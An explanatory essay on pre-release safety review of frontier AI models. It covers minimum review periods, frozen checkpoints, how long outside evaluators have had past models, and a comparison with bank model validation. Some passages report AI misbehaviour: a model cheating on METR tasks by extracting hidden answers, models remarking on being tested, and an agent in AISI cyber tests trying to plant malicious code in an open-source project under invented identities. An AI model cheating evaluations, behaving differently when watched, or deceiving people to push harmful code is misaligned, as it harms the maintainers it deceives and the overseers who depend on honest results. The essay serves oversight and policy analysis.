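# Minimum review periods and frozen checkpoints in AI safety review

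## What a minimum review period and a frozen checkpoint are

Before a company releases a frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its time), people test it for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and for bad behaviour, such as lying to users. The testers include internal reviewers, who are employees who test or challenge the model but did not build it, and contracted reviewers, which are outside organisations that get access to the unreleased model by agreement with its developer. A minimum review period would guarantee both groups a set amount of time for this work, and a frozen checkpoint would guarantee that the company releases the same model they tested.

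Without those guarantees, a review can go as follows. An outside organisation gets access on a Monday and has to report the following Monday. Its staff spend a day or two connecting their test software to the company's interface, then run the tests they already have from earlier models. Meanwhile, the company's engineers keep training the model, so the report describes a version they have already replaced, and the company releases the replacement. The company can then truthfully say that outside experts tested the model before launch, though none of them tested the version that customers use. The one-week window is realistic, since outside evaluators of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

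### The last weeks before a release

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, in a main training run called pretraining. The resulting model has much of the finished model's knowledge but does not yet work as an assistant. In post-training, engineers train it further to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests, often until shortly before release. This stage can also improve skills such as programming, so a late change may alter what the model can do as well as how it behaves.

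During training, engineers save copies of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each copy is called a checkpoint, or a snapshot in many company documents. Companies also make versions for testing, such as a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. When an ordinary version declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, a tester cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has it but was trained to refuse. Testing the helpful-only version removes much of that doubt.

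At some point the company picks a release candidate, the version it intends to ship unless review finds a reason not to. There may be several candidates, since each repair produces a new one. Around this time, or earlier, employees start using the model for their own work. This internal deployment carries risks, because a model that writes and runs code inside the company can reach the company's systems. The company also adds filters, which block some inputs and outputs, and a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The released system consists of the weights, prompt, filters, tools and serving software. The company then decides whether to release it, and usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests.

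Internal reviewers can begin during post-training because they already have access to the checkpoints. Contracted reviewers usually start later, once the company has a version it thinks is worth sharing, and they first need accounts, a working interface and a confidentiality agreement. They therefore start during the busiest part of the process, when engineers are still fixing problems and the launch date is close.

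Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, gives dates for part of this sequence. Early signs during training worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour internal review of the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) before letting staff use it widely. The review was meant to give some assurance that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. Outside groups, including government bodies, also tested the model for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. Anthropic published the card on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, and limited the release to a small number of partners. Unless the card states otherwise, its results come from the final snapshot, so most of the published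 tests cover a later checkpoint than the one reviewed before internal use.

Even a review of the final weights can leave out part of the released system. In September 2026 Anthropic released two products with identical weights, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable, for general use, has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity; Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) specifies which product each test used. Outside evaluators worked with different iterations of the model, some with harmlessness training and some without. When Anthropic tested the model on its chat site, safety instructions in the system prompt measurably improved its handling of harmful requests. A reviewer should test with safeguards off to learn what the weights can do, and with them on to learn what a member of the public could get out of the product.

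### Why each safeguard needs the other

A minimum review period is a guaranteed minimum time between reviewers' first working access and the release decision. If reviewers have been granted access but get only error messages, the period has not started. It ends when executives make up their minds, even if the launch is still a week away.

A frozen checkpoint is a version of a model that the company keeps unchanged for review and may not alter before release without a recorded decision. If reviewers find that the model gives usable instructions for a weapon, the company should retrain it, but it has to record the decision to change the checkpoint and tell the reviewers, so that they can work out which of their results still hold.

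Even a long review can understate what a model can do if the checkpoint isn't frozen. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the newer one was the first model to solve both of the institute's cyber ranges, simulated networks that an attacker has to get through from start to finish. The older one, then, had not solved both. Testers who spent months on the older checkpoint alone could have written a thorough report and still understated what the newer one could do. This is one pair of checkpoints and one kind of skill, and test conditions may have differed between the two rounds, so the example doesn't establish a typical rate of change. But both checkpoints had the same name, so anyone who knew only that the institute had "tested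 Mythos Preview" would not have known which one the results described.

Freezing a checkpoint is also not enough if reviewers have too little time to test it. A company could fix its release candidate on a Friday, give reviewers exactly the right weights, and launch the following Tuesday. Charnock and colleagues judge that even with one to three weeks, outside evaluators can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They can try basic prompts and run public benchmarks, but they usually cannot design a new test, build the software that a model needs for an unfamiliar task, or repeat a run that broke. Much of that work is elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. With too little elicitation, a model will look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. Testers with no time for a second run may also mistake a fluke for a dangerous capability. These judgements are based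 on published evaluations and expert discussion, not on experiments. They also assume that the number of evaluators stays the same, so that more weeks mean more hours of expert work.

Lengthening the review without freezing the checkpoint can also widen the gap between the model that evaluators test and the one that the company releases. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier developers have signed, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change a good deal in that time, so evaluators may end up testing a version too unlike the released one. That seems right, since a company is unlikely to stop working on its model for four weeks. Freezing the checkpoint solves this problem but keeps the engineers' latest improvements out of the release.

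### Floor, ceiling and waiting period

A minimum review period is the least time reviewers must be given. Companies and governments also set maximum periods and waiting periods, which are easy to confuse with minimum review periods because all three are stated in days.

A ceiling limits how long reviewers may hold a model, which protects the developer from delay. The United States adopted one in June 2026 through the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), officials are to design a voluntary framework under which a developer may give the federal government access to a highly capable model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days. The phrase "up to 30 days" would allow a developer to give only two. The order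 also disclaims any authority to create compulsory licensing or preclearance, as quoted in the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not yet check whether it also set a minimum.

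Twenty business days is about four weeks, so the European and American figures are nearly the same, but the European figure is a minimum and the American one is a maximum. An evaluator who got only three days would therefore have grounds for complaint only under the European figure. The European figure also applies to independent evaluators, while the American one applies to testing by the government itself.

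A waiting period delays something for a set time, whether or not anyone examines anything. Some American states, for example, make couples wait a few days between getting a marriage licence and marrying, but no official reviews the couple during that time. An AI company could promise to hold every finished model for two weeks before launch. The wait might do some good, since staff could raise doubts and security teams could prepare. But if reviewers have no access to the model, or have access only to some other version, the company can keep its promise without any review of the finished model. Anyone who reads about a "30-day pre-release period" therefore needs to check whether 30 days is a minimum or a maximum, and who has access to the model during that time.

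### Effective challenge

Reviewers can have plenty of time with the right model and still achieve nothing. Banking has a standard for useful review, called effective challenge. In 2011 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, defined it for the quantitative models that banks use to make loans and measure risk, as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get changes made. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), another US bank regulator's copy of the same guidance, explains that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Incentives to object are stronger when reviewers are separate from the developers, and when pay and company culture support criticism. Competence means the technical knowledge to do the analysis. Influence comes from formal authority, standing in the organisation and the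 backing of senior managers, and without it nobody may act on what the reviewers find. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the 2011 text in April, keeps the idea but describes it in terms of expertise, independence, and standing and influence. The revised guidance does not cover generative AI, so it does not bind AI developers who adopt effective challenge.

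Every condition in both versions depends on reviewers having enough time and access to the right model, though neither version lists these as conditions. A virologist who gets two days cannot use most of what she knows. Reviewers lose influence when a finding concerns an old checkpoint, because a product manager can reply that the new version has probably fixed the problem, and the reviewer cannot show otherwise. Incentives also suffer when reviewers must request each extra day from the people whose launch they are delaying. An outside organisation that hopes to be invited back may decide not to ask.

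There is a fair case for having no guarantee and letting managers grant enough time and a stable version whenever a model calls for it. A minor update needs less scrutiny than a large jump in capability, and one fixed number of days suits both badly. Audits of the model itself also directly delay releases, may need to be repeated, and may be infeasible for models that developers revise rapidly before deployment, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) observe in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They cite a pace of roughly one major release every 110 days, so 20 business days of review would take up about a quarter of that interval.

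Leaving review time to managers' discretion is a problem because the managers who decide often answer for the launch date too, and they decide when another week's delay would hurt them most. Gomez and colleagues themselves list competitive pressure among the reasons that developers hurry. Outsiders can in principle check whether reviewers had 20 days with the weights that shipped, but they have little hope of checking whether a manager's judgement was sound. The choice is between a guaranteed minimum time with the version that will ship, which a company could set aside only openly and for stated reasons, and a review in which management decides how long reviewers get and which version they examine.

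## How much time and which model versions reviewers have had since 2023

So far, managers at AI companies have decided case by case how long outside reviewers get and which version they receive, with widely varying results. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, first got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. A year later, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in the same week as Astra's release without giving the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) any access beforehand, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026).

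Dates like these appear in system cards, evaluators' reports and news stories. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects many of them as quotations. miclchen compiled the list with help from Claude Opus 4.6, spot-checked and corrected it, and advises readers to check the original documents. The list is more useful for finding sources than as a source itself, though its entries on GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 agree with what METR, the Future of Life Institute (an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety) and Anthropic published.

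### Access time and testing time

Calendar access runs from the day a reviewer can first use the model until its release. Testing time is the part of that period when staff do work that can still reach the people deciding on release. For GPT-5 the two differed by about a week. According to miclchen's dates, METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results 22 days later, on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, 28 days after METR first had access. METR described the evaluation as taking three weeks. The 28 days include exactly 20 weekdays before launch day, which matches the European code's figure, but METR's review meets that figure only if the last week counts, and it is unclear whether METR still had access then.

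Two organisations can also report different lengths for the same review. For o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, OpenAI reported a review of 15 days and METR reported three weeks. The figures agree if OpenAI counted only working days.

Weekends take up a large share of a short review period. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, eight days that included the Easter weekend. AISI had Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days starting on a Thursday, six of them weekdays. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had the same model for one week, including at least two or three days of red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws).

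Fast access to a model can make up for some lost days. Apollo had high-throughput access to GPT-6 Astra for two of its three days, with a view of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. For a single simulated task, OpenAI reports 10,000 baseline runs and 20,000 control runs. A team with working test software can therefore collect many results in a couple of days, but it can't design new experiments that quickly. Apollo received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second on Monday 26 January, and the model was released on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment.

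Reviewers may also spend most of a review period on a version that the company will not release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives unusually full dates. SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated launch-candidate configurations on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio first got access. SecureBio had only seven days between receiving the launch-candidate configurations and delivering its final report.

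When a source gives only dates, the table's access column shows the time from first access to release. A dash means the source gives no figure.

| Model and release | Reviewer | Calendar access | Testing time | Version tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruiting began about 7 months before release | – | – | miclchen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Unnamed outside groups | "A number of weeks" | – | February 2024 checkpoint | miclchen |
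| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 10 weeks before release | – | Various snapshots | miclchen |
| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | METR | 15 days | 12 days | – | miclchen |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 9 days | 6 days | – | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | – | Mostly one week | – | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | – | Earlier checkpoint | METR; miclchen |
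| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | – | 15 days or three weeks | – | miclchen |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 28 days | Three weeks | Outside assessors as a group had early checkpoints and launch candidates | miclchen; Future of Life Institute |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | AISI | 7 days | Under a week | Early snapshot | miclchen; Future of Life Institute |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | – | Two weeks | – | miclchen |
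| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | AISI | 11 days from start of testing | 8 days | Early snapshot | Anthropic; miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week | At least 2–3 days of red-teaming | – | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | AISI | – | 3 working days | – | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | – | – | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo | 12 days | Shorter than the access | Two checkpoints | miclchen |
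| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | – | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | METR | – | – | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | – | – | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | AISI | None | None | None | Ticong |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Apollo | – | 3 days | Near-final version | OpenAI |
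| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | SecureBio | 22 days | 18 days to final report | Early variant, then launch-candidate configurations | SecureBio |

### The press reports of 2024 and 2025

The table covers outside reviewers, but two newspapers have reported on how much time OpenAI's own staff had. In July 2024 the *Washington Post*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had squeezed its staff's tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date. A spokesperson said the company had not cut corners on safety, though the launch had been stressful for its teams.

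GPT-4o's outside red-teamers had much longer. OpenAI gave them successive snapshots from early March to late June, so they had about ten weeks before the launch and continued for weeks after it. Both accounts can be true, since they concern different people doing different work. But someone who knew only about the ten weeks would overestimate how much time OpenAI allowed for safety testing.

The *Financial Times* published the second account on 11 April 2025. According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate OpenAI's models. They said the testing had become less thorough, with fewer resources and less time to reduce the risks testers found. OpenAI was preparing to release o3 the following week. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety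 tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* cites the newspaper's finding that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called the change reckless. Some researchers inside OpenAI thought the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

The newspaper also reported that some tests used earlier versions of models, not the ones OpenAI released. OpenAI replied that it still prioritized safety, using automated tools and tests of "near final" models.

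The published review periods support part of the newspaper's account. METR had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for a week, which fits the account on both time and version. OpenAI had released that model about six weeks before the newspaper's report. But METR's work on o3 took about three weeks, at roughly the time when the newspaper's sources were describing reviews that lasted days, so OpenAI was evidently giving some reviewers much more time than others. The six months reported for GPT-4 fits OpenAI's statement that it began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before release, although a recruiting date doesn't show how long any one expert had the model.

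OpenAI's point about automation has some merit. Software can rerun existing tests on a new checkpoint overnight, so a review that uses only those tests needs fewer days than it did in 2022. Automation helps less with a capability that nobody has tested before, because someone still has to work out what to measure. The phrase "near final" doesn't specify what changed between the tested model and the final one.

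### Earlier checkpoints and final ones

After that report, OpenAI seems to have given outside reviewers versions closer to the released model, though its improvement on review time is less clear. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. For GPT-5, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside assessors had received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards.

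Even with a final checkpoint, reviewers may not get a reliable result. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated in more of its attempts than any public model METR had evaluated with the same test software, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away an answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. METR did not publish how long it had access, so outsiders cannot tell whether a few more weeks would have let it repair the tasks and rerun them.

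OpenAI gave SecureBio both early and late access to GPT-6.2 Astra. The first variant had its system-level biological classifiers (filters that sit outside the model) switched off. Earlier models in that condition had often refused requests in SecureBio's screening-evasion test, but this one rarely did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. Variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw was in one layer of protection and would not necessarily have reached the public. Early access gave OpenAI time to fix the flaw, and the later variant let SecureBio check the fix. All the variants shared one underlying checkpoint, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 did, but had different safeguard configurations.

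Anthropic gave AISI early snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic ran its own tests on the Opus 4.5 snapshot and compared it with the released model. It found no significant change in sabotage-related behaviour, so it expected that AISI's tests would find no sabotage in the final model either.

But one of AISI's findings was less accurate for the released model. AISI had reported that remarks about being tested appeared less than half as often in the snapshot's output as in Sonnet 4.5's, in 12.7% of scenarios against 26.5% without reasoning, and 17.1% against 36.3% with it. Anthropic found that such remarks were somewhat more common in the released model than in the snapshot. AISI's figures therefore overstate the improvement customers received, though Anthropic did not publish by how much. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the comparison, since a reader of AISI's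 findings alone would not have known about the change. But Anthropic was assessing its own model, and AISI did not repeat its tests on the final version.

The slowest tests tend to be run on the oldest versions. Anthropic ran its red-teaming and uplift trials for Opus 4.5 on an earlier helpful-only snapshot because they take longer than automated tests. (An uplift trial measures how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help.) It then used the automated tests to check that the earlier snapshot performed as well as the released model. This is a sensible way to save time if the automated tests measure the same skills as the trials, but companies run trials with people partly because automated tests miss some of those skills.

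Anthropic also tested several snapshots of Opus 4.5 for dangerous capabilities and reported the highest score any of them reached. Different snapshots did best in different fields, so the published scores need not all come from one model. Taking the highest score is a cautious way to estimate an upper limit on capability, but it means that a high score in the card is not always a measurement of the model Anthropic released.

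### Mythos 5.1 and the missing test

METR had access to Mythos 5.1 through Anthropic's interface for ten business days and could see the model's reasoning. It called its assessment preliminary. In the findings that Anthropic published, METR lists its primary evidence as information from the company: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR supplemented this with a small number of its own evaluations. Company information can save a reviewer weeks, but a reviewer who relies on it is partly checking the developer's argument rather than testing the model.

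AISI had no access to the model before its release. Ticong cites a *Financial Times* report in which people familiar with the matter described concern about the decision within the British government and AISI. The Cabinet Office told the newspaper that AISI continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic. Neither side disclosed whether AISI would get access later.

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations may not explain the decision, because AISI had tested Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction. Another possible reason is an incident a few weeks earlier. AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 cyber test runs, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators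 found no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the developer's cyber safeguards. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened containment. The connection is a guess, since nobody has publicly linked the incident to the decision on Mythos 5.1.

AISI did test GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released two days after Mythos 5.1. OpenAI reports that limited testing time restricted how deeply AISI could analyze whether people could monitor the model's reasoning, and that AISI could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent. So within one week, with the same skills and staff, AISI had too little time with Astra and none with Mythos 5.1.

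Outside testing of Anthropic's models continued with the next release, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) dates to 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a METR report on Mythos 5.2's capabilities among the contents of the new system card.

### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked companies for the longest continuous access they had given any outside evaluator before a release. OpenAI answered more than two weeks and at most three, Google DeepMind more than three weeks and at most five, and xAI more than five weeks. xAI also said it had released the same model version that it used in the final round of safety evaluations. The institute found no information on outside evaluation for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba, and it listed no longest period for Anthropic or the Chinese company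 Z.ai.

On these answers, xAI did best on both time and version, and OpenAI's longest review window was the shortest of the three. But OpenAI named its evaluators, while Google DeepMind and xAI did not, so outsiders can't ask those two companies' evaluators whether they agree with the answers. The question also asked for the longest window, so a company that gave one group six weeks and five other groups two days each could truthfully answer "more than five weeks". And xAI's two answers may not describe the same review, because the evaluator with the longest access may have spent most of it on versions from before the final round.

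Google gave reviewers access to a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro dated 6 May, with safety filters disabled, but it is unclear how much the later release differed from that version. The Google figures are from 2024 and 2025, so they may not reflect the company's current practice.

In the same survey, xAI said all outside tests were finished before its staff used the model widely, while OpenAI said they were finished only afterwards. An outside reviewer of an OpenAI model could therefore have had three weeks before the public release and still have finished too late to affect the model's first wide use inside the company.

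### Undisclosed windows and confidential reviews

miclchen lists only reviews with a stated or approximate length, and many models had outside testing with no published length at all. It is hard to know which way this tilts the record. Companies have reason to publish windows that sound generous. Evaluators have reason to mention a short window when they need to explain thin results. Apollo did so with GPT-6 Astra: it cited both the limited time and the model's frequent remarks about being tested when it warned that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Dates of publication are a poor substitute for dates of access. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, which doesn't settle whether the testing began before it.

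Confidentiality also affects what evaluators can publish. METR evaluated GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol under non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve both write-ups. METR noted in its GPT-5 report that none of its other published reports had needed such approval. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said it understood OpenAI's review as a check for confidential information and had not changed its conclusions because of it. It also warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An evaluator in that position might leave out a complaint about time, although OpenAI did publish Apollo's warning about Astra.

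The least information is available about internal reviewers, even though Anthropic runs most of its evaluations in-house. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic said that one team tests the model and writes a report, a second team reviews and criticises the report, and the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer then decide which safeguards the model requires. It did not say how long any of these steps takes. OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that can block Astra-based models from internal use, followed by an initial period of restricted deployment, but did not say how long either lasts. One of the few published figures is the 24 hours Anthropic set for a review before staff could widely use Mythos Preview. Otherwise, the evidence on how much time employees had comes mostly from unnamed people who spoke to newspapers, and it concerns one company.

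### Whether the windows have shrunk

Reported testing periods for OpenAI's models fell from months to days, though they did not necessarily keep getting shorter after that. Some of the apparent fall comes from a change in the kind of review being reported. The six months for GPT-4 and ten weeks for GPT-4o cover broad red-teaming by outside experts, who saw successive versions as OpenAI trained them. The periods of about a week cover structured tests that organisations ran on one or two checkpoints near the end of development.

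Comparing one reviewer's access to one company's models over time avoids most of this problem. METR's testing time on OpenAI's models rose from six days for o1-preview to about three weeks for o3 and GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 and 18 days from first access to final report with GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither sequence is a steady decline. AISI's access to Anthropic's models looks more like one, with about a week for Sonnet 4.5, eight days for Opus 4.5, three working days for Opus 4.6 and none for Mythos 5.1. But AISI also tested Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 in between, and neither side has published how long it had, so the decline may not have been steady.

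Review windows do not seem to be longer for more dangerous models either. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, at which its own policy required safeguards even for internal use. SecureBio had about three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra and found no distinct step change in biological capability. The two organisations were testing for different risks, and OpenAI may have given other reviewers longer with GPT-6 Astra. Still, if a policy matched review time to risk, the published figures should show some sign of it, and it is hard to find one. Windows have varied by company, model and reviewer since 2024, and an evaluator cannot predict the length of its next review from its last one.

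## How banks schedule model validation, and how backlogs form

Large banks review many more models than AI companies do, and they schedule most of those reviews in advance. They use models to decide who gets a loan, to price derivatives and to estimate how much they would lose in a recession. In a process called model validation, employees who did not build a model check that it is sound and fit for its use. The comparison with AI is loose, because a loan model is much simpler than a frontier AI model and its failures mostly cost money. But an AI company that guaranteed review time would have to work out, as banks have, when a review is due and what to do when reviewers can't keep up.

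### From inventory to revalidation

Suppose a bank builds a model to predict which small businesses will fail to repay their loans. The model's owner, usually a manager in the lending business, enters it in the bank's inventory of models. Under SR 11-7, the 2011 US guidance that the FDIC later adopted, a useful entry includes the dates of past and planned validations, any exceptions to policy, and how long the bank expects the model to remain valid. A manager can then sort the inventory by date to find overdue validations. A variation that needs its own validation gets its own entry. By that standard, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 would probably need separate entries, even though they have identical weights.

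The bank then assigns the model a risk tier based on how much money depends on it, how complex it is and how uncertain its inputs are. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says in its examiner handbook *Model Risk Management* that banks typically use these tiers to decide how often and how thoroughly to validate each model, and how many staff to assign.

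Before the bank first uses the model, validators examine its design and data and repeat some of the developers' tests. Where they can, they also back-test it by comparing its forecasts for a past period with what happened. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that learns of a significant flaw should keep the model out of use, or allow only tightly limited use, until staff fix it. For smaller flaws, validators and the model's owner agree on a repair date and track whether the owner meets it.

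Validation continues after approval. Staff monitor the model's forecasts, check at intervals whether the last validation still holds, and eventually repeat the full validation. A material change, one large enough that staff can no longer rely on earlier test results, also calls for a new validation.

If the business needs a model before validators have finished, risk staff can grant a temporary exception that sets a date for completing the work and limits the model's use until then. The bank in this example might use its new model only for loans under $50,000 and have a loan officer check each decision. Internal auditors later compare records of use with records of validation. Reports to senior managers and directors may also count the models with overdue validations, the models in use without validation and the models with temporary exemptions, as the OCC suggested. An AI company could easily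 produce the same three counts for its checkpoints.

### What regulators require on timing

American regulators discuss the timing of validation in the 2011 guidance, the OCC's handbook and the revised guidance of April 2026. The British equivalent is *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks.

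| Text | Before first use | Afterwards | If the business can't wait | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2011 | Rigor "in line with the potential risk" | Review "at least annually"; full validation "at some fixed interval" | Temporary exceptions, with "timelines for completing validation work and limits on model use" | FDIC |
| Examiners' handbook | "A model should be validated before it is put into use" | Frequency depends on risk | Examiners assess the bank's "compensating controls" | OCC |
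| UK statement, 2023 | Whoever approves a model ensures that staff act on validators' recommendations | Frequency "commensurate with the associated model tier" | Risk staff may "temporarily grant exceptions" | PRA |
| US guidance, 2026 | Validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use" | Frequency varies with purpose, method and changes | "An urgent business need" may justify earlier use, with controls | Federal Reserve |

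None of these texts sets a minimum number of days for validation. Regulators tell banks what to finish and roughly when, but let them decide how long to spend on it. A three-day review and a three-month review could both be finished before a model's first use. The regulators' main safeguard against the three-day review is the principle that important models should get more rigorous validation, but an examiner would usually apply it months later, when the model is already in use.

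The American guidance in force in December 2026 is the text that the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued on 17 April 2026. The OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook in the bulletin announcing the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026). Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*, an article for bank auditors, still treated the April text as current on 3 December.

The revision loosened the timetable by dropping the annual review and the full validation at a fixed interval. Regulators also no longer list validation dates among the items in a model inventory. They say that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act if poor model management leads a bank to adopt unsafe practices or break the law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC had already told community banks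 in 2025 that they did not have to validate models every year.

The Federal Reserve kept the conditions on using a model before validation is complete. The bank should pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them, and consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. But examiners may now spend less time checking whether banks do this. Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* that the OCC and the FDIC told their examiners in August to concentrate on material financial risks. An overdue validation of a minor model could easily not count as a material risk.

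The British statement took effect on 17 May 2024 and covers firms with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Each firm assesses itself against the principles at least once a year, and a named senior manager is responsible for making sure it has plans to fix any shortcomings. The PRA has since revised the statement, according to a notice in its online rulebook in November 2026, so a bank should check the 2023 wording against the latest version.

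### The Federal Reserve's eight-week window

Banks usually report overdue validations to their own directors and examiners, so outsiders have little data on how long validations take or how many are late. One of the fullest public accounts concerns the Federal Reserve's own models. In annual stress tests, the Fed estimates how the largest American banks would fare in a severe recession. It expects its staff to validate the models behind those estimates by the standards it wrote for banks. The Federal Reserve OIG, its internal watchdog, assessed this validation work in *The Board Identified Areas of Improvement for Its Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015).

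For the 2014–2015 test, the Fed recruited about 85 reviewers from across its offices. They met the developers and then had eight weeks to examine the models and write their reports. The validation unit sorted the findings by severity and passed them on. Developers had to respond to every critical finding before the Fed used the model, and reviewers had three more weeks to check the changes.

This schedule resembles a minimum review period, since everyone knew in advance how long the review would last. But as in some of the AI reviews, the reviewers had less working time than calendar time, because they did the work alongside their normal jobs. Someone who could spare two days a week would have had 16 working days in the eight weeks. The Fed's own validation unit compared the Fed with large banks, which generally had full-time validators working all year, and concluded that the largest gap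 was in the Fed's staffing and the limited time this left for validation. One team also lost part of its window waiting for access to the model's data.

Developers could also make limited changes after the review window had closed, with approval from the group that oversaw their work, sometimes to fix problems that the reviewers had found. By then the reviewers had gone back to their usual jobs. Several told the Federal Reserve OIG that they could not check late changes before the Fed used the models. Some checked the changes a year later, and others had not known about them. The validation unit found a significantly higher risk of error in models that had changed substantially after review.

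The Fed had begun to tighten its procedures before the report came out. Developers had to describe each late change in detail and get approval for it, and the oversight group logged the changes. But the group sent the log to the validation unit only after the Fed had put the models into use, too late for validators to object. The Fed also had no formal process for deciding which changes were material enough to need validation, whereas European Union rules sort changes to some bank models by their importance. For new models, the Fed adopted a two-year cycle, so developers could not normally propose a model and use it in the stress test in the same year.

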